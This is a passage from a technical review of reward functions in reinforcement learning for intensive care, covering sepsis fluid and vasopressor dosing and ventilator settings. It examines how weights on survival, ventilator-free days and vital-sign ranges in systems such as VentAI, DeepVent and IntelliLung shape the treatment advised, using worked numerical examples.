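The reward has no constant for death. The team excluded admissions in which the patient died in hospital because they considered such deaths largely due to factors other than weaning. That is reasonable for most of these deaths, but it also excludes any patient who died because the breathing tube was removed too soon. The program can therefore learn from the records that early extubation leads to reintubation, but not that it can cause death.

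In the test admissions, the program's ventilation choices matched the hospital's in roughly 85% of steps. No patient needed reintubation when the choices matched completely, and reintubations became more common as the choices diverged. This is weak evidence that the program's choices were better, because patients who recover smoothly are probably also those whom everyone would treat the same way. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their results were quite sensitive to the relative weights in the reward, and suggest inferring a reward from clinicians' behaviour instead.

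Extubation guidelines are still used to judge such programs. Chang and Kuo (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, tested five rewards in a simulated patient environment and found that some RL programs met the guidelines more often than physicians did, especially for the sickest patients. However, a program can meet the guidelines without its patients being able to breathe unaided two days later.

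### Survival alone: VentAI

Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, took the opposite approach with VentAI and rewarded only survival. The system chooses tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2 every four hours for up to 72 hours, with seven levels for each setting and therefore 343 combinations. The reward is:

r = +100 at the end of the record if the patient survived, −100 if the patient died, and 0 at every other step

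Death means death within 90 days for the 11,943 periods of ventilation from MIMIC-III, and death in hospital for the 25,086 periods from the second database, which did not record 90-day mortality. In MIMIC-III, 15.8% of patients died within 90 days and 11.1% died in hospital, so the choice of definition matters here, as it did in the sepsis studies.

VentAI bases its reward on mortality because there is strong evidence that ventilator-induced lung injury raises the risk of death. This evidence justifies counting deaths, but it does not make them a good measure of how well a clinician set the ventilator. Even doubling breath size in the ARDS Network trial raised mortality by only about nine percentage points. Most adjustments are much smaller, and most of VentAI's patients would have survived anyway.

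Two case histories in the paper show how large a benefit can be attributed to ventilator settings under this reward. A 46-year-old man with end-stage kidney disease and an 82-year-old man recovering in a cardiac surgery unit both died, so each record received a reward of −100. For the settings that VentAI would have chosen, the model estimated rewards of +96 and +98. Ignoring discounting, +96 corresponds to a 98% chance of survival. Few clinicians would believe that different breath sizes and oxygen levels over three days could have made death so unlikely. Peine and colleagues write that correct ventilator settings alone do not explain the size of the estimated benefit.

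Much of VentAI's advice was nonetheless conventional. It chose breaths of 5–7.5 millilitres per kilogram about three times as often as clinicians had and never chose breaths above 15, although the reward has no term for breath size. It also chose FiO2 above 55% about 60% less often. This second difference is harder to interpret because clinicians give the most oxygen to the sickest patients, so high FiO2 is associated with death in the records whether or not it does harm.

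Peine and colleagues suggest that a more specific reward, such as one based on the risk of lung injury, might link ventilator settings more closely to their effects.

### Survival and a severity score: DeepVent

Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the same three settings and the same 72 hours for DeepVent, but added feedback at every step. The terminal reward is +1 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −1 if not. At every other step, the reward is:

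r = (next score − current score) / (maximum score − minimum score)

The score is a shortened APACHE II, which rises as measurements move away from normal. It covers temperature, mean blood pressure, heart rate, blood pH, sodium, potassium, creatinine, white blood cells and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. The team left out breathing rate and FiO2, the fraction of oxygen in inhaled air, because a program that earned points for "normal" values might avoid giving more oxygen to a patient who needed it. They also left out haematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood, because too many values were missing.

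As printed, the formula gives a positive reward when the patient gets worse, since a higher score means more severe illness. The 2023 conference version has the same sign. This is presumably an error, since the stated purpose is to encourage improvement. The rest of this discussion assumes that a falling score gives a positive reward.

Under standard APACHE II scoring, the nine measurements add up to at most 44 points, unless acute kidney failure doubles the creatinine points. A fall in the score from 20 to 18 therefore earns 2/44, or about 0.045. Without discounting, a rise followed by an equal fall cancels out, unlike in the 2017 sepsis reward with its capped lactate term, and the intermediate rewards add up to at most 1 point, while survival and death are 2 points apart.

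Discounting greatly reduces the weight of the terminal reward in early decisions. Kondrup and colleagues tried five discount factors and chose γ = 0.75 for training. In a full record of 18 steps, the terminal reward is multiplied by 0.75^17, or about 0.0075, when calculating the value of the first action. The difference between survival and death shrinks from 2 points to 0.015, which is less than the 0.023 points for immediately improving the severity score by one point. The team's main objective was to keep patients alive in the long term, yet at this discount factor the first choices depend mostly on short-term changes in the severity score.

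The team estimated returns from the terminal reward alone, and physicians averaged 0.502. With the training discount factor, γ = 0.75, a return that high is possible only if the record ends within about three steps. The team therefore cannot have used that factor to evaluate full-length records, and presumably used one closer to 1. DeepVent scored 0.743 with the severity score in its training reward and 0.729 without it. This small gain is in estimated survival, which hardly counted at the start of a record in the reward used for training.

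The severity score also depends on treatments outside DeepVent's control. GCS accounts for up to 12 of the 44 points, and Peine and colleagues point out that it reflects sedating drugs as well as disease. If a nurse reduces the sedation and the patient wakes up, the reward improves, and the program may credit the ventilator setting in use at the time.

Besides the discount factor, a multiplier on the intermediate reward can change the balance between short-term and final rewards. *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, a supplement to a Dutch study of COVID-19 patients, varies this multiplier from 0.25 to 8.

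### One hour in IntelliLung

Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, argue that mortality is a poor measure of ventilation because it also depends on the underlying disease and the patient's other illnesses. Their system chooses six settings every hour, and they developed it with clinicians on the records of 12,572 patients from Europe and the United States. The primary objective is to shorten ventilation and the secondary one is to keep the patient's measurements within safe limits. The reward for each hour has three parts:

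r = range reward − 1 + w × VFD / maximum VFD

The range reward is the weighted share of seven measurements that are within their safe ranges. The table applies the team's ranges and weights to an invented patient:

| Measurement | Safe range | Weight | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pH | 7.30–7.45 | 2 | 7.28 | 0 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 60–109 | 1 | 72 | 1 |
| PaO2, oxygen pressure in arterial blood (mmHg) | 55–80 | 2 | 75 | 2 |
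| SaO2, oxygen saturation in arterial blood (%) | 88–96 | 2 | 94 | 2 |
| PaCO2, carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood (mmHg) | 28–55 | 2 | 58 | 0 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 70–109 | 1 | 104 | 1 |
| SpO2, oxygen saturation from a skin sensor (%) | 88–96 | 2 | 95 | 2 |
| Total | | 12 | | 8 |

The range reward is 8/12, or 0.667. The fixed penalty of 1 per hour equals the highest possible range reward, so the program cannot profit from keeping a patient with good readings on the ventilator for the sake of those readings. For the last term, suppose that this patient survives after 12 days of ventilation, that the maximum is 30 days and that w is 0.5. The patient then has 18 ventilator-free days, and the reward for the hour is:

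r = 0.667 − 1 + 0.5 × 18/30 = −0.033

If the same patient had died on the ventilator, VFD would be zero and the reward for this hour would be −0.333. The program can use the final outcome in the reward for an earlier hour because it learns from completed records.

None of the weights is above 2, but some of the measurements overlap. PaO2, SaO2 and SpO2 all track oxygen in the blood. SaO2 and SpO2 are two ways of measuring the same saturation, and PaO2 largely determines it. Together they have 6 of the 12 points, so a single change in FiO2 can gain or lose half of the range reward. Blood pH and PaCO2 have another 4 points and are closely linked, since carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic. Blood pressure and heart rate share the remaining 2. In effect, oxygen counts six times as much as blood pressure, even though each oxygen measurement has only twice the weight.

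The range reward has no term for tidal volume or driving pressure. In the patient above, larger breaths would clear more carbon dioxide and might bring both PaCO2 and pH into range. That would add 4/12, or 0.333, to the hour's reward, as much as the difference between death on the ventilator and survival with 20 ventilator-free days. Any lung damage would lower the reward only if it lengthened ventilation or contributed to death. The team's wide PaCO2 range reduces this problem by allowing levels well above the usual 35–45 mmHg, which leaves room for small breaths. The reward still creates a strong incentive to correct PaCO2 when it is just outside the range.

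Readings just outside a range also score the same as readings far outside it. A PaO2 of 81 scores zero, as does one of 40, although only the second is an emergency. In the British oxygen trial, mortality was nearly the same with less oxygen as with usual care, which suggests that readings slightly above 80 do little harm.

### What ventilator-free days assume

Critical care researchers have used "free days" for decades. *Re-analysis of ventilator-free days (VFD) in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) studies* (2023) traces the idea to 1992. *Relevant Outcomes in Pediatric Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Studies* gives the usual formula, which subtracts a survivor's days on the ventilator from 28. Patients who die or need the ventilator for 28 days or more score zero.

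The formula has no visible weight for a death, but it implies one. Consider two invented policies, each with 100 patients, and assume that every survivor is off the ventilator within 28 days:

| | Deaths | Ventilator days per survivor | Mean VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 30 | 8 | 0.70 × (28 − 8) = 14.0 |
| Policy B | 33 | 6 | 0.67 × (28 − 6) = 14.7 |

Policy B scores higher, although three more patients die. At policy A's average ventilation time, each extra death removes 20 ventilator-free days, so the three deaths subtract 60 days from the total. The 67 survivors each gain two ventilator-free days, which adds 134. Policy B would still score higher with 36 deaths, six more than policy A.

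Many clinicians and patients would reject that exchange, but people can adopt the measure without stating it. The exchange also depends on how long patients need ventilation. Saving someone who then needs 3 days of ventilation adds 25 ventilator-free days, while saving someone who needs 25 days adds only 3. A survivor who spends a month on the ventilator counts the same as a patient who died on the first day. The measure therefore gives the least credit for saving patients who recover slowly, who are often the sickest.

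The length of follow-up is another hidden weight. If researchers counted ventilator-free days over 90 days instead of 28, policy A would score 57.4 and policy B 56.3, reversing their order. The two policies tie when follow-up lasts about 53 days. A longer follow-up makes a life count for more without changing the two days saved on the ventilator.

The main argument for using VFD in clinical trials is statistical. Deaths are relatively rare and most treatments change mortality only slightly, so a trial that measures mortality alone may need thousands of patients. If a treatment both saves lives and shortens ventilation, a combined measure can detect the benefit with fewer patients. Yousuf and colleagues add the clinical argument that getting patients off the ventilator sooner is worthwhile even when it saves no lives, because long ventilation causes complications. Several large trials have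 used VFD as their main outcome.

This defence is strongest when deaths and ventilator time rise and fall together, but they don't always. *Challenges and limitations of using ventilator-free days as an outcome* (2024) grew out of planning for a trial of prone positioning, in which patients with ARDS lie face down. The planners considered VFD because they expected it to give more statistical power. But in an earlier trial, PROSEVA, prone positioning had greatly reduced mortality without clearly affecting the duration of ventilation. In the ARDS Network trial of small breaths, mortality fell but ventilation lasted longer. In LaSRS, a trial of steroids for persistent ARDS, mortality rose but ventilation was shorter. Treatments that clinicians were seriously considering have therefore produced conflicts like the one between policies A and B.

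Trial investigators can also report deaths and ventilator days separately next to the combined score, so a reader who sees 33 deaths against 30 can reject policy B. An RL program learns only from the total. It also searches many possible treatments for whatever raises that total, so it is more likely than a trial of one planned treatment to find options that save ventilator days but cause more deaths.

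### Deaths and reintubations after the tube comes out

Definitions of VFD differ in how they score patients who come off the ventilator and die later. If a patient comes off on day 10 and dies on day 20, the usual definition gives zero, but a literal reading of "days alive and free of mechanical ventilation" gives 10. Yousuf and colleagues chose the literal reading in 2025 because they wanted the score to distinguish patients who died on the ventilator from those who came off it before dying.

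This choice gives survival even less weight in the reward, though it has some appeal because a death long after extubation may have nothing to do with the ventilator. With a 30-day maximum, a patient who comes off the ventilator on day 5 and dies on day 25 gets 20 ventilator-free days, while a patient who comes off on day 12 and survives gets 18. The reward would favour the first outcome, although clinicians and families would prefer the second.

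The team appears to have changed this rule before publishing the final paper, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions* (2026). According to an online summary of the paper, the final formula sets the days to zero if the patient dies, whether on the ventilator or afterwards. This removes the reversal in the example above, but extra days can still offset deaths, as in every version of VFD.

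For failed extubations, the formula counts only the days before the tube goes back in. Suppose a patient comes off the ventilator on day 4, goes back on it on day 6 and comes off for good on day 8. The first period of ventilation scores 2 days, the same score as 28 unbroken days on the ventilator. That penalty is severe for a failure that added two days of ventilation. It follows from the formula's definition and depends on how soon the failure occurs, so there is no need for a separate reintubation constant like the one in Prasad's program.

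IntelliLung also adds the VFD term at every hour of the stay, rather than once at the end, because discounting would shrink a single final reward too much. In one version of the system, the discount factor is 0.99 per hour, so a reward at the end of ten days has only about 9% of its value when discounted back to the first hour. A larger weight would make up for this but would outweigh the hourly readings near the end.

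Because the ventilator-free-day (VFD) term is added every hour, a longer stay collects it more times. Yousuf and colleagues argue that this does not matter, since the term falls to zero as ventilation approaches the maximum. This is only partly right, as an example with two survivors shows. Their readings are always in range, so the range reward and the hourly penalty cancel out. With w = 0.5 and a 30-day maximum, a patient who comes off the ventilator after two days receives 0.467 per hour for 48 hours, while one who comes off after five days receives 0.417 per hour for 120 hours. With the discount factor of 0.99, the totals at the start are 17.9 and 29.2, so three extra days on the ventilator produce a higher total reward.

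When no more than half of the weighted readings are in range, the hourly total is negative and a shorter stay earns the higher reward. In the team's tests, higher Q-values tended to go with shorter stays, so the problem may not affect many real patients. But it affects those with the best readings, who are often ready to come off the ventilator. A single reward at extubation would avoid this problem.

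### How the IntelliLung team selected its reward

The 2025 version leaves w to be tuned. For the final version, Yousuf and colleagues used multi-objective optimisation, a family of methods for choosing among options that do well on different goals, and report that this balanced the clinical objectives more equitably. According to the online summary, they measured how closely the Q-values from each candidate reward tracked VFD and how closely they tracked the range reward. They then used the Tchebycheff method to choose the candidate whose largest shortfall from the best achievable result on each goal was smallest.

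Suppose the best achievable correlations are 0.6 with VFD and 0.4 with the range reward. A candidate that reaches 0.5 and 0.3 falls short by 0.1 on both. Another that reaches 0.6 and 0.1 matches the best VFD correlation but falls short by 0.3 on the range reward. The method picks the first candidate, whereas a designer who cared mainly about VFD would pick the second. According to the summary, the winning reward included the VFD term at every hour, with w = 0.5.

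This procedure is more systematic than trying weights until the results look sensible, and it prevents either goal from being ignored. It still requires a judgment about weights, because it treats a shortfall of 0.1 in one correlation as equal to the same shortfall in the other. The summary also reports that experts from several hospitals had agreed on the seven measurements and their weights beforehand, so the optimisation did not adjust the six points for oxygen.

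The comparison also did not consider deaths separately from ventilator time. Both of its goals were already combinations, and survival counted only as part of VFD. Changing w would change how much VFD matters relative to blood gases and heart rate, but the VFD term would score policy B above policy A at any value of w.

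## How much do the weights change the treatment advised?

Changing the reward can greatly change the treatment advised, even when the patients and the algorithm stay the same. In one sepsis experiment, a program with a long-term reward advised the largest fluid dose 40% of the time. Few teams have deliberately varied the reward, and their results also depend on chance and on technical choices unrelated to the goals of care.

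### Long-term rewards and larger fluid doses in sepsis

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained a program on data from 7,956 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III to choose one of five fluid doses and one of five vasopressor doses every hour. Its standard reward was the hourly fall in the predicted log odds of death within 30 days. The team then tried long-term rewards, which depended on how long the patient lived and, for patients alive after a year, on the SOFA score at the end of the stay. A constant, C, set how much the SOFA score counted, from a lot at low values of C to not at all at high values.

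With every value of C, the program advised high fluid doses more often than with the standard reward. At C = 100, it advised the highest dose 40% of the time. The advice also varied considerably with C, so two teams that both cared about long-term survival could have advised different doses because they disagreed about how much organ function should count.

Part of the difference may be due to chance, because programs of this kind start from random settings. Lu and colleagues trained each version five times. With the long-term rewards, the advice varied more between the five runs, although the runs had similar Q-values. Other design choices also had large effects. When the team left past treatment out of the patient's state, the program advised 1.6–1.8 times as much vasopressor and 1.7–3.1 times as much fluid.

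Lu and colleagues suggest that such sensitivity could mean either that the choice matters and designers must get it right, or that the method is so unstable that a minor change can alter its advice. Both are probably true of the reward. Different goals should lead to different advice, but they should not make the advice depend more on the random starting point.

Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri, in *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, made a smaller change, using 20,496 ICU stays from the same database. They trained one program on 90-day survival alone and another on the same reward plus a penalty whenever mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mmHg. For patients with low blood pressure, the penalty led the program to recommend less fluid and more frequent aggressive doses of vasopressors. Xu and colleagues warned about this kind of effect in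 rewards for blood pressure.

### Six weights for Dutch COVID-19 patients

The largest experiment of this kind concerns ventilation. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, used 1,118 admissions of COVID-19 patients from a database of 25 Dutch ICUs. Every hour, their programs chose a range for PEEP and a range for FiO2, or no invasive ventilation. The reward was:

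r = w × intermediate reward + terminal reward

The terminal reward applied only at the last step, and the weight w was 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8.

The intermediate reward depends on two measurements. The P/F ratio is the oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by FiO2, and it falls as the lungs get worse at taking up oxygen. Dead space is the part of each breath that removes no carbon dioxide. The supplement, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, lists the points. A P/F ratio above 300 earns 3 points, for example, and most other changes earn or lose 1. (As printed, a large rise in the P/F ratio loses a point and a large rise in dead space can earn one. Both rules make clinical sense if "change" means the earlier value minus the later one.)

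The terminal reward is much larger. A death in the ICU subtracts 300 points in the first 72 hours, 200 up to day 7, 100 up to day 28 and 200 after that, with further penalties for deaths in hospital. For survivors, leaving the ICU quickly adds up to 150 points and going home adds up to another 150. The team would have preferred to measure quality of life but had too little information from after discharge.

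The six weights cover a wide range of priorities. The average admission lasted 12.8 days, or about 307 hours. Without discounting, a patient who earned 1 intermediate point per hour over that time would collect 77 points at the lowest weight and about 2,460 at the highest. The best possible terminal reward is 300, so the final outcome dominates at the lowest weight and gas exchange dominates at the highest.

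Roggeveen and colleagues called their test *cross off-policy evaluation*, or cross-OPE. It has five steps:

1. Train models with each of the six weights, using many network designs and training settings. The team trained 69,120 models.
2. Take two policies from each model, 138,240 in all. One always picks the setting with the highest Q-value. The other, called "king-knight", can move only one step from the current PEEP or FiO2, which rules out abrupt changes.
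3. Estimate from past records how well each policy would have done, using the weight from its own training. Here 17,182 policies performed well.
4. Score those policies again with the other five weights.
5. Keep the ones that still perform well. In this study 9,635 passed, and the other 44% failed.

A policy can fail by gaining intermediate points but losing terminal points. In an invented example, policy A earns 20 more intermediate points per patient than clinicians do, but 30 fewer terminal points. Policy B earns 5 more intermediate points and 10 more terminal points than clinicians do.

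| Total gain over clinicians | w = 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | −25 | −20 | −10 | +10 | +50 | +130 |
| Policy B | +11 | +13 | +15 | +20 | +30 | +50 |

If a team trained both policies at w = 8 and scored them only at that weight, A would look far better. Cross-OPE shows that A improves gas exchange but leads to worse final outcomes, and that it does worse than clinicians at any weight below 1.5.

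Roggeveen and colleagues suggest that the failures may reflect overfitting or policies that do not generalise. Another possible cause is the reward itself, since Policy A does exactly what it was rewarded for. Errors in the estimates probably explain some failures too. The 44% is a share of policies, so it does not measure how many patients would have received different settings.

A policy can pass the test without being the best choice. Policy B passes at every weight, but someone who valued gas exchange eight times as much would be better off with A. Cross-OPE finds policies that improve on clinicians across a range of priorities, which is useful when people can't agree on one weight, but it doesn't determine which weight is right.

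The test also varies only w, one of the reward's many numbers. In all six versions of the reward, postponing a death in the ICU from day 2 to day 10 gains at least 200 points, while sending a patient home instead of to a nursing home gains 100. Families might well disagree with that ordering. The test can also miss clinical problems. One model's policies did well in both rounds of scoring, but the model gave such low Q-values to PEEP of 10–14 with 80–100% oxygen that it would rarely have recommended that combination. The team thought this bias could rule the model out for clinical use.

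### How a large final reward drowns the smaller ones

A goal can have a term in the reward and still have almost no influence. Yousuf and colleagues compared three rewards for IntelliLung, using the same data and algorithm. They measured how closely the average Q-value for each period of ventilation tracked time in the safe ranges and the length of ventilation:

| Reward | Correlation with time in safe ranges | Correlation with length of ventilation |
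|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days and safe ranges | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Survival only | −0.04 | −0.31 |
| Survival and safe ranges | 0.04 | −0.33 |

Adding a reward for safe ranges to the survival reward made almost no difference. Survival earned 100 points and death lost 100, while staying within the safe ranges earned at most 1 point per hour. At the start of a record of average length, about 100 hours, with a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, surviving rather than dying is worth 74 points. Raising the range reward from 60% to 70% of its maximum throughout is worth 6.3. Patients differ greatly in their chances of survival, so survival largely determines which of them have high Q-values.

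Yousuf and colleagues conclude that the program ignored the safe ranges. But the correlations compare different patients, while the advice depends on comparing two settings for the same patient. A difference of 6.3 points could still affect that advice, because it equals 8.5 percentage points in the chance of survival, and few changes of setting affect survival that much. However, the program must estimate the effect on survival, and an error of nine percentage points would outweigh the 6.3 points. A large terminal reward multiplies such errors along with the real effects.

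The last column of the table is less favourable to the team's design, because the Q-values tracked shorter ventilation, the team's primary objective, about equally well with all three rewards.

Reducing the terminal reward causes the opposite problem because discounting leaves little of it in the early hours of a stay. The team therefore gave the reward for ventilator-free days at every hour. A discount factor closer to 1 would preserve more of the terminal reward in those early hours, but it can make Q-values much less reliable when data are scarce.

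Large changes in weights do not always matter. Chang and Kuo trained seven algorithms with five rewards and tested them on simulated patients. Their standard reward gives points for vital signs within range, subtracts points for abrupt changes in settings and for every hour that passes, and ends with +10 if the patient meets the extubation criteria and −10 otherwise. The other four removed the penalty for abrupt changes, removed the rewards for vital signs, removed the final reward, or raised it to ±100.

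When the final reward was ten times larger, one algorithm brought the sickest patients to the extubation criteria in 16.0 hours instead of 16.8. Removing the rewards for vital signs cut another algorithm's time from 17.2 to 16.2 hours. But with the larger final reward, the algorithms more often chose settings that clinicians had not used in similar patients, and fewer patients met the criteria.

These effects are small, probably because the goals in this reward mostly align. The extubation criteria require an acceptable breathing rate, heart rate and oxygen level, so a program that improves the vital signs also brings the patient closer to extubation. Weights matter most when the goals conflict, as when a vasopressor raises blood pressure but risks damaging the fingers.

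### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers add intermediate rewards either to help the program learn faster how to save lives or to make something besides survival count. If they only want faster learning, they can add rewards in a way that doesn't change the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the conditions. The designer chooses a *potential*, Φ, which gives every state a score, and adds this amount to the reward at each step:

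F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

This is called *potential-based shaping*, and the health-score part of the *medR* reward has the same form. As in that reward, the scores along the way cancel out. If the potential is zero once the stay is over, only −Φ(first state) remains. The first state is the same whatever the clinician does next, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

Take the invented patient with septic shock from the introduction, for whom starting norepinephrine at once improved lactate but lowered survival from 80% to 75%. Let the potential be minus the lactate level, with γ = 0.9 as before. Suppose lactate goes from 4.0 to 4.6 to 3.1 with fluid first, and from 4.0 to 3.4 to 2.8 with norepinephrine first. The added rewards are:

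- Fluid first: −0.14 + (0.9 × 1.81) + (0.81 × 3.10) = 4.0
- Norepinephrine first: 0.94 + (0.9 × 0.88) + (0.81 × 2.80) = 4.0

The program gets feedback on lactate at every step, but the total is 4.0 either way. The simple lactate reward from the introduction lacks this property:

| Q-value | Fluid first (80% survive) | Norepinephrine first (75% survive) |
|---|---|---|
| Survival reward only | 7.29 | 6.08 |
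| Plus 1 point for each fall in lactate, minus 1 for each rise | 7.19 | 7.98 |
| Plus potential-based shaping | 11.29 | 10.08 |

Only the simple lactate reward ranks norepinephrine first. Shaping raises both Q-values by 4.0, so it doesn't change their order. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learning with a shaping reward is equivalent to learning without one from different starting values, so a good potential has the same effect as better starting values.

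Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of reward for moving between states may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the problem. They traced some well-known failures in RL to such rewards.

Small departures from the formula can matter. DeepVent's intermediate reward is a difference in severity scores, but it leaves out the γ that multiplies the next state's score. If the score improves by two points in one step and worsens by two in the next, the program gains 0.045 and then loses 0.034 after discounting at DeepVent's factor of 0.75, a net gain of 0.011. Discounted to the start of a full record, the whole difference between survival and death was 0.015. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* raises a similar concern about a sepsis reward based on changes in the predicted risk of death.

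Shaping that is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged cannot add a new goal. If the original reward counts only survival, the best policy will still optimize survival alone, even if the shaping term includes kidney failure or lost fingers. Xu and colleagues gave up the guarantee in *medR* for this reason. A team that wants a second goal to count has to change the best policy, so it needs a weight for that goal.

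### Beating clinicians at a game they were not playing

Most claims that a program outperforms clinicians rest on scores calculated with the reward the program was trained to maximise, because the field judges a policy by its expected total reward. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) gives this standard definition of a policy's quality. The program therefore has an advantage over clinicians, who never saw the reward.

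In the introduction's example, treatment A has 80% survival and 30% complications, while treatment B has 78% and 15%. Suppose clinicians use A because they would accept ten complications to prevent one death, while the program's designers would accept only five. The designers therefore give complications a weight of 0.2, so A scores 0.74 and B scores 0.75, and the program chooses B. With the clinicians' weight of 0.1, A scores 0.77 and B scores 0.765. The program's choice is better only by the designers' values, and it results in two more deaths per hundred patients.

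Under the IntelliLung team's own reward, clinicians scored −8.83 and the three trained policies scored between −6.90 and −3.02. The best-scoring policy's settings differed most from those in the records, so it had the least data supporting it.

In Drudi and colleagues' study, the program with the blood pressure penalty unexpectedly had a higher estimated value than the survival-only program (lower confidence limits of 88.64 and 86.01). If the penalty can only subtract points, the program trained with it would score at least as high on survival alone. But given enough data, the survival-only program should have the best survival score. Either the survival-only program had not learned its goal well, which is plausible when feedback comes only at the end, or the difference is due to error in the estimates.

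### What survives when the measure changes

Some researchers have judged policies by a measure that none of them trained on. Xu and colleagues had a separate language model write a reward for this purpose and used it to score every policy on three tasks:

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
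| Intermediate rewards only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Both | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| *medR* (version using GPT-4) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Every program still scored better than clinicians, but in sepsis most of the gain came from the choice of training reward. The survival-only program scored 9 points higher than clinicians, while *medR* scored 42 points higher than clinicians. In dialysis, the four programs had similar scores, and their wide confidence intervals overlapped almost completely.

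The outside reward removes the simplest form of circularity, but it also weights some goals more heavily than others. If it mainly rewards stable measurements, programs trained on measurements will rank above those trained on survival. That would explain the order of the programs in sepsis just as well as Xu and colleagues' view that survival is too noisy a signal to learn from.

Patients' actual outcomes are a more convincing measure. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Feng and co-workers trained the same algorithm on 25,370 ICU stays with four different rewards. One used survival alone, one added SOFA and lactate to survival, one combined survival with a general early warning score, and one was derived from discharge summaries. The researchers considered it meaningless to compare scores based on different rewards, so they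 measured how far clinicians' doses were from each program's advice and whether patients did worse when the distance was larger, after adjusting for age and severity.

Adding SOFA and lactate to survival made little difference to how strongly distance from the program's advice was linked with death or organ support. For each standard deviation of extra distance, the odds of death were about 65% higher with both the survival program and the SOFA-lactate program, and patients had 0.62 and 0.64 fewer days free of organ support, respectively, in the first week. The program based on discharge summaries had a similar link with death (about 62% higher odds) but a stronger one with organ support (0.84 fewer days free of it).

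These figures do not show that following the advice helps. Sicker patients receive larger doses, so their treatment is further from the advice of any program that recommends small ones. Adjusting for severity does not seem to have removed this problem. As a control, the researchers also measured distance from a policy of random doses, and each extra standard deviation was associated with 4.2 *fewer* hours until shock resolved. This probably reflects severity, because random doses are higher on average than those most patients receive, and the patients furthest from them tend to be those who needed little treatment.

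RL programs claimed to beat clinicians also need to be compared with simpler methods. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments and criticised the field for using inconsistent measures and leaving out simple baselines, including programs that only imitate clinicians. In Chang and Kuo's simulator, 39% of the sickest simulated patients met the extubation criteria under the physician policy, which reproduces the mix of settings in the records. The best RL programs raised this to 95%, but a program that only learned to copy physicians, and never used the reward, reached 92%.

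## Whose judgments fix the weights?

Most of the weights in ICU rewards come from the research teams that built the programs. Clinicians have more often supplied the list of measurements and the ranges that count as safe. Some teams copied their weights from an earlier study or took them from a severity score, and at least one asked physicians for them. The researchers recorded no disagreement over the weights in any of the ten studies in the table below.

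### Tuning, copying and advice from colleagues

Raghu and colleagues chose the constants in their 2017 sepsis reward by trying different values. Their team included an intensive care doctor, Matthieu Komorowski, but they do not mention asking any clinician how large a fall in lactate should make up for a one-point rise in SOFA. With their constants, that rise lowers the reward by 0.125 points, and a fall in lactate of about 0.06 mmol/L makes up for it. Laboratories usually report lactate to the nearest 0.1, so the smallest fall a doctor could see on the chart would outweigh the worsening of an organ.

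Other researchers have reused such numbers. *The Health Gym*, a collection of artificial patient records, used a reward from Raghu's group to check that programs trained on artificial and real records recommend similar doses. Almost any reasonable reward would do for that check. The choice matters more in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024), which used DeepVent's reward for a program that chooses ventilator settings. Copying makes studies easier to compare, but after a number has been copied a few times, it can look like an accepted clinical value even though one team picked it for technical reasons.

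Even when clinicians took part, their role in setting the weights is often unclear. Prasad and colleagues obtained their limits for vital signs from clinicians in Pennsylvania but do not say who chose the seven constants that multiply them. In IntelliLung, which has 15 medical and technical partners, clinicians helped choose the patient measurements and the ranges for each ventilator setting. They also helped decide that a six-hour gap in the records marks the end of a period of ventilation. Yet in their 2025 paper, Yousuf and colleagues list the weights of 1 and 2 without explaining who set them. Only the online summary of the final version mentions that experts from several hospitals agreed on them.

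*medDreamer* (2025), which covers sepsis and ventilation, says that clinicians predefined the constants for SOFA and lactate and the size of the terminal reward. The description is too brief to show whether this means a panel of specialists or a single colleague. The paper does not say who chose the two constants in the ventilation reward, which are for oxygen saturation and blood pressure.

Parbhoo and colleagues used the predicted risk of death, as the clinicians they worked with advised, so a statistical model set the weights. These reflect how well a measurement predicts death rather than how much anyone cares about it. In their HIV reward, the team gave the amount of virus more weight than the number of immune cells because it often gives an earlier sign that treatment is failing. They also tested other proportions. Sepsis and ventilation researchers have seldom given a clinical reason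 like this for a weight.

In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to study when to start vasopressin. Their reward subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 when the norepinephrine dose falls, so before discounting, 20 dose reductions offset one death. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, find these values intuitive but object that they lack "empirical calibration". The OVISS team also tested equal weights, but Murray and colleagues point out that this made death count for even less, and recommend testing a version in which the small rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for death.

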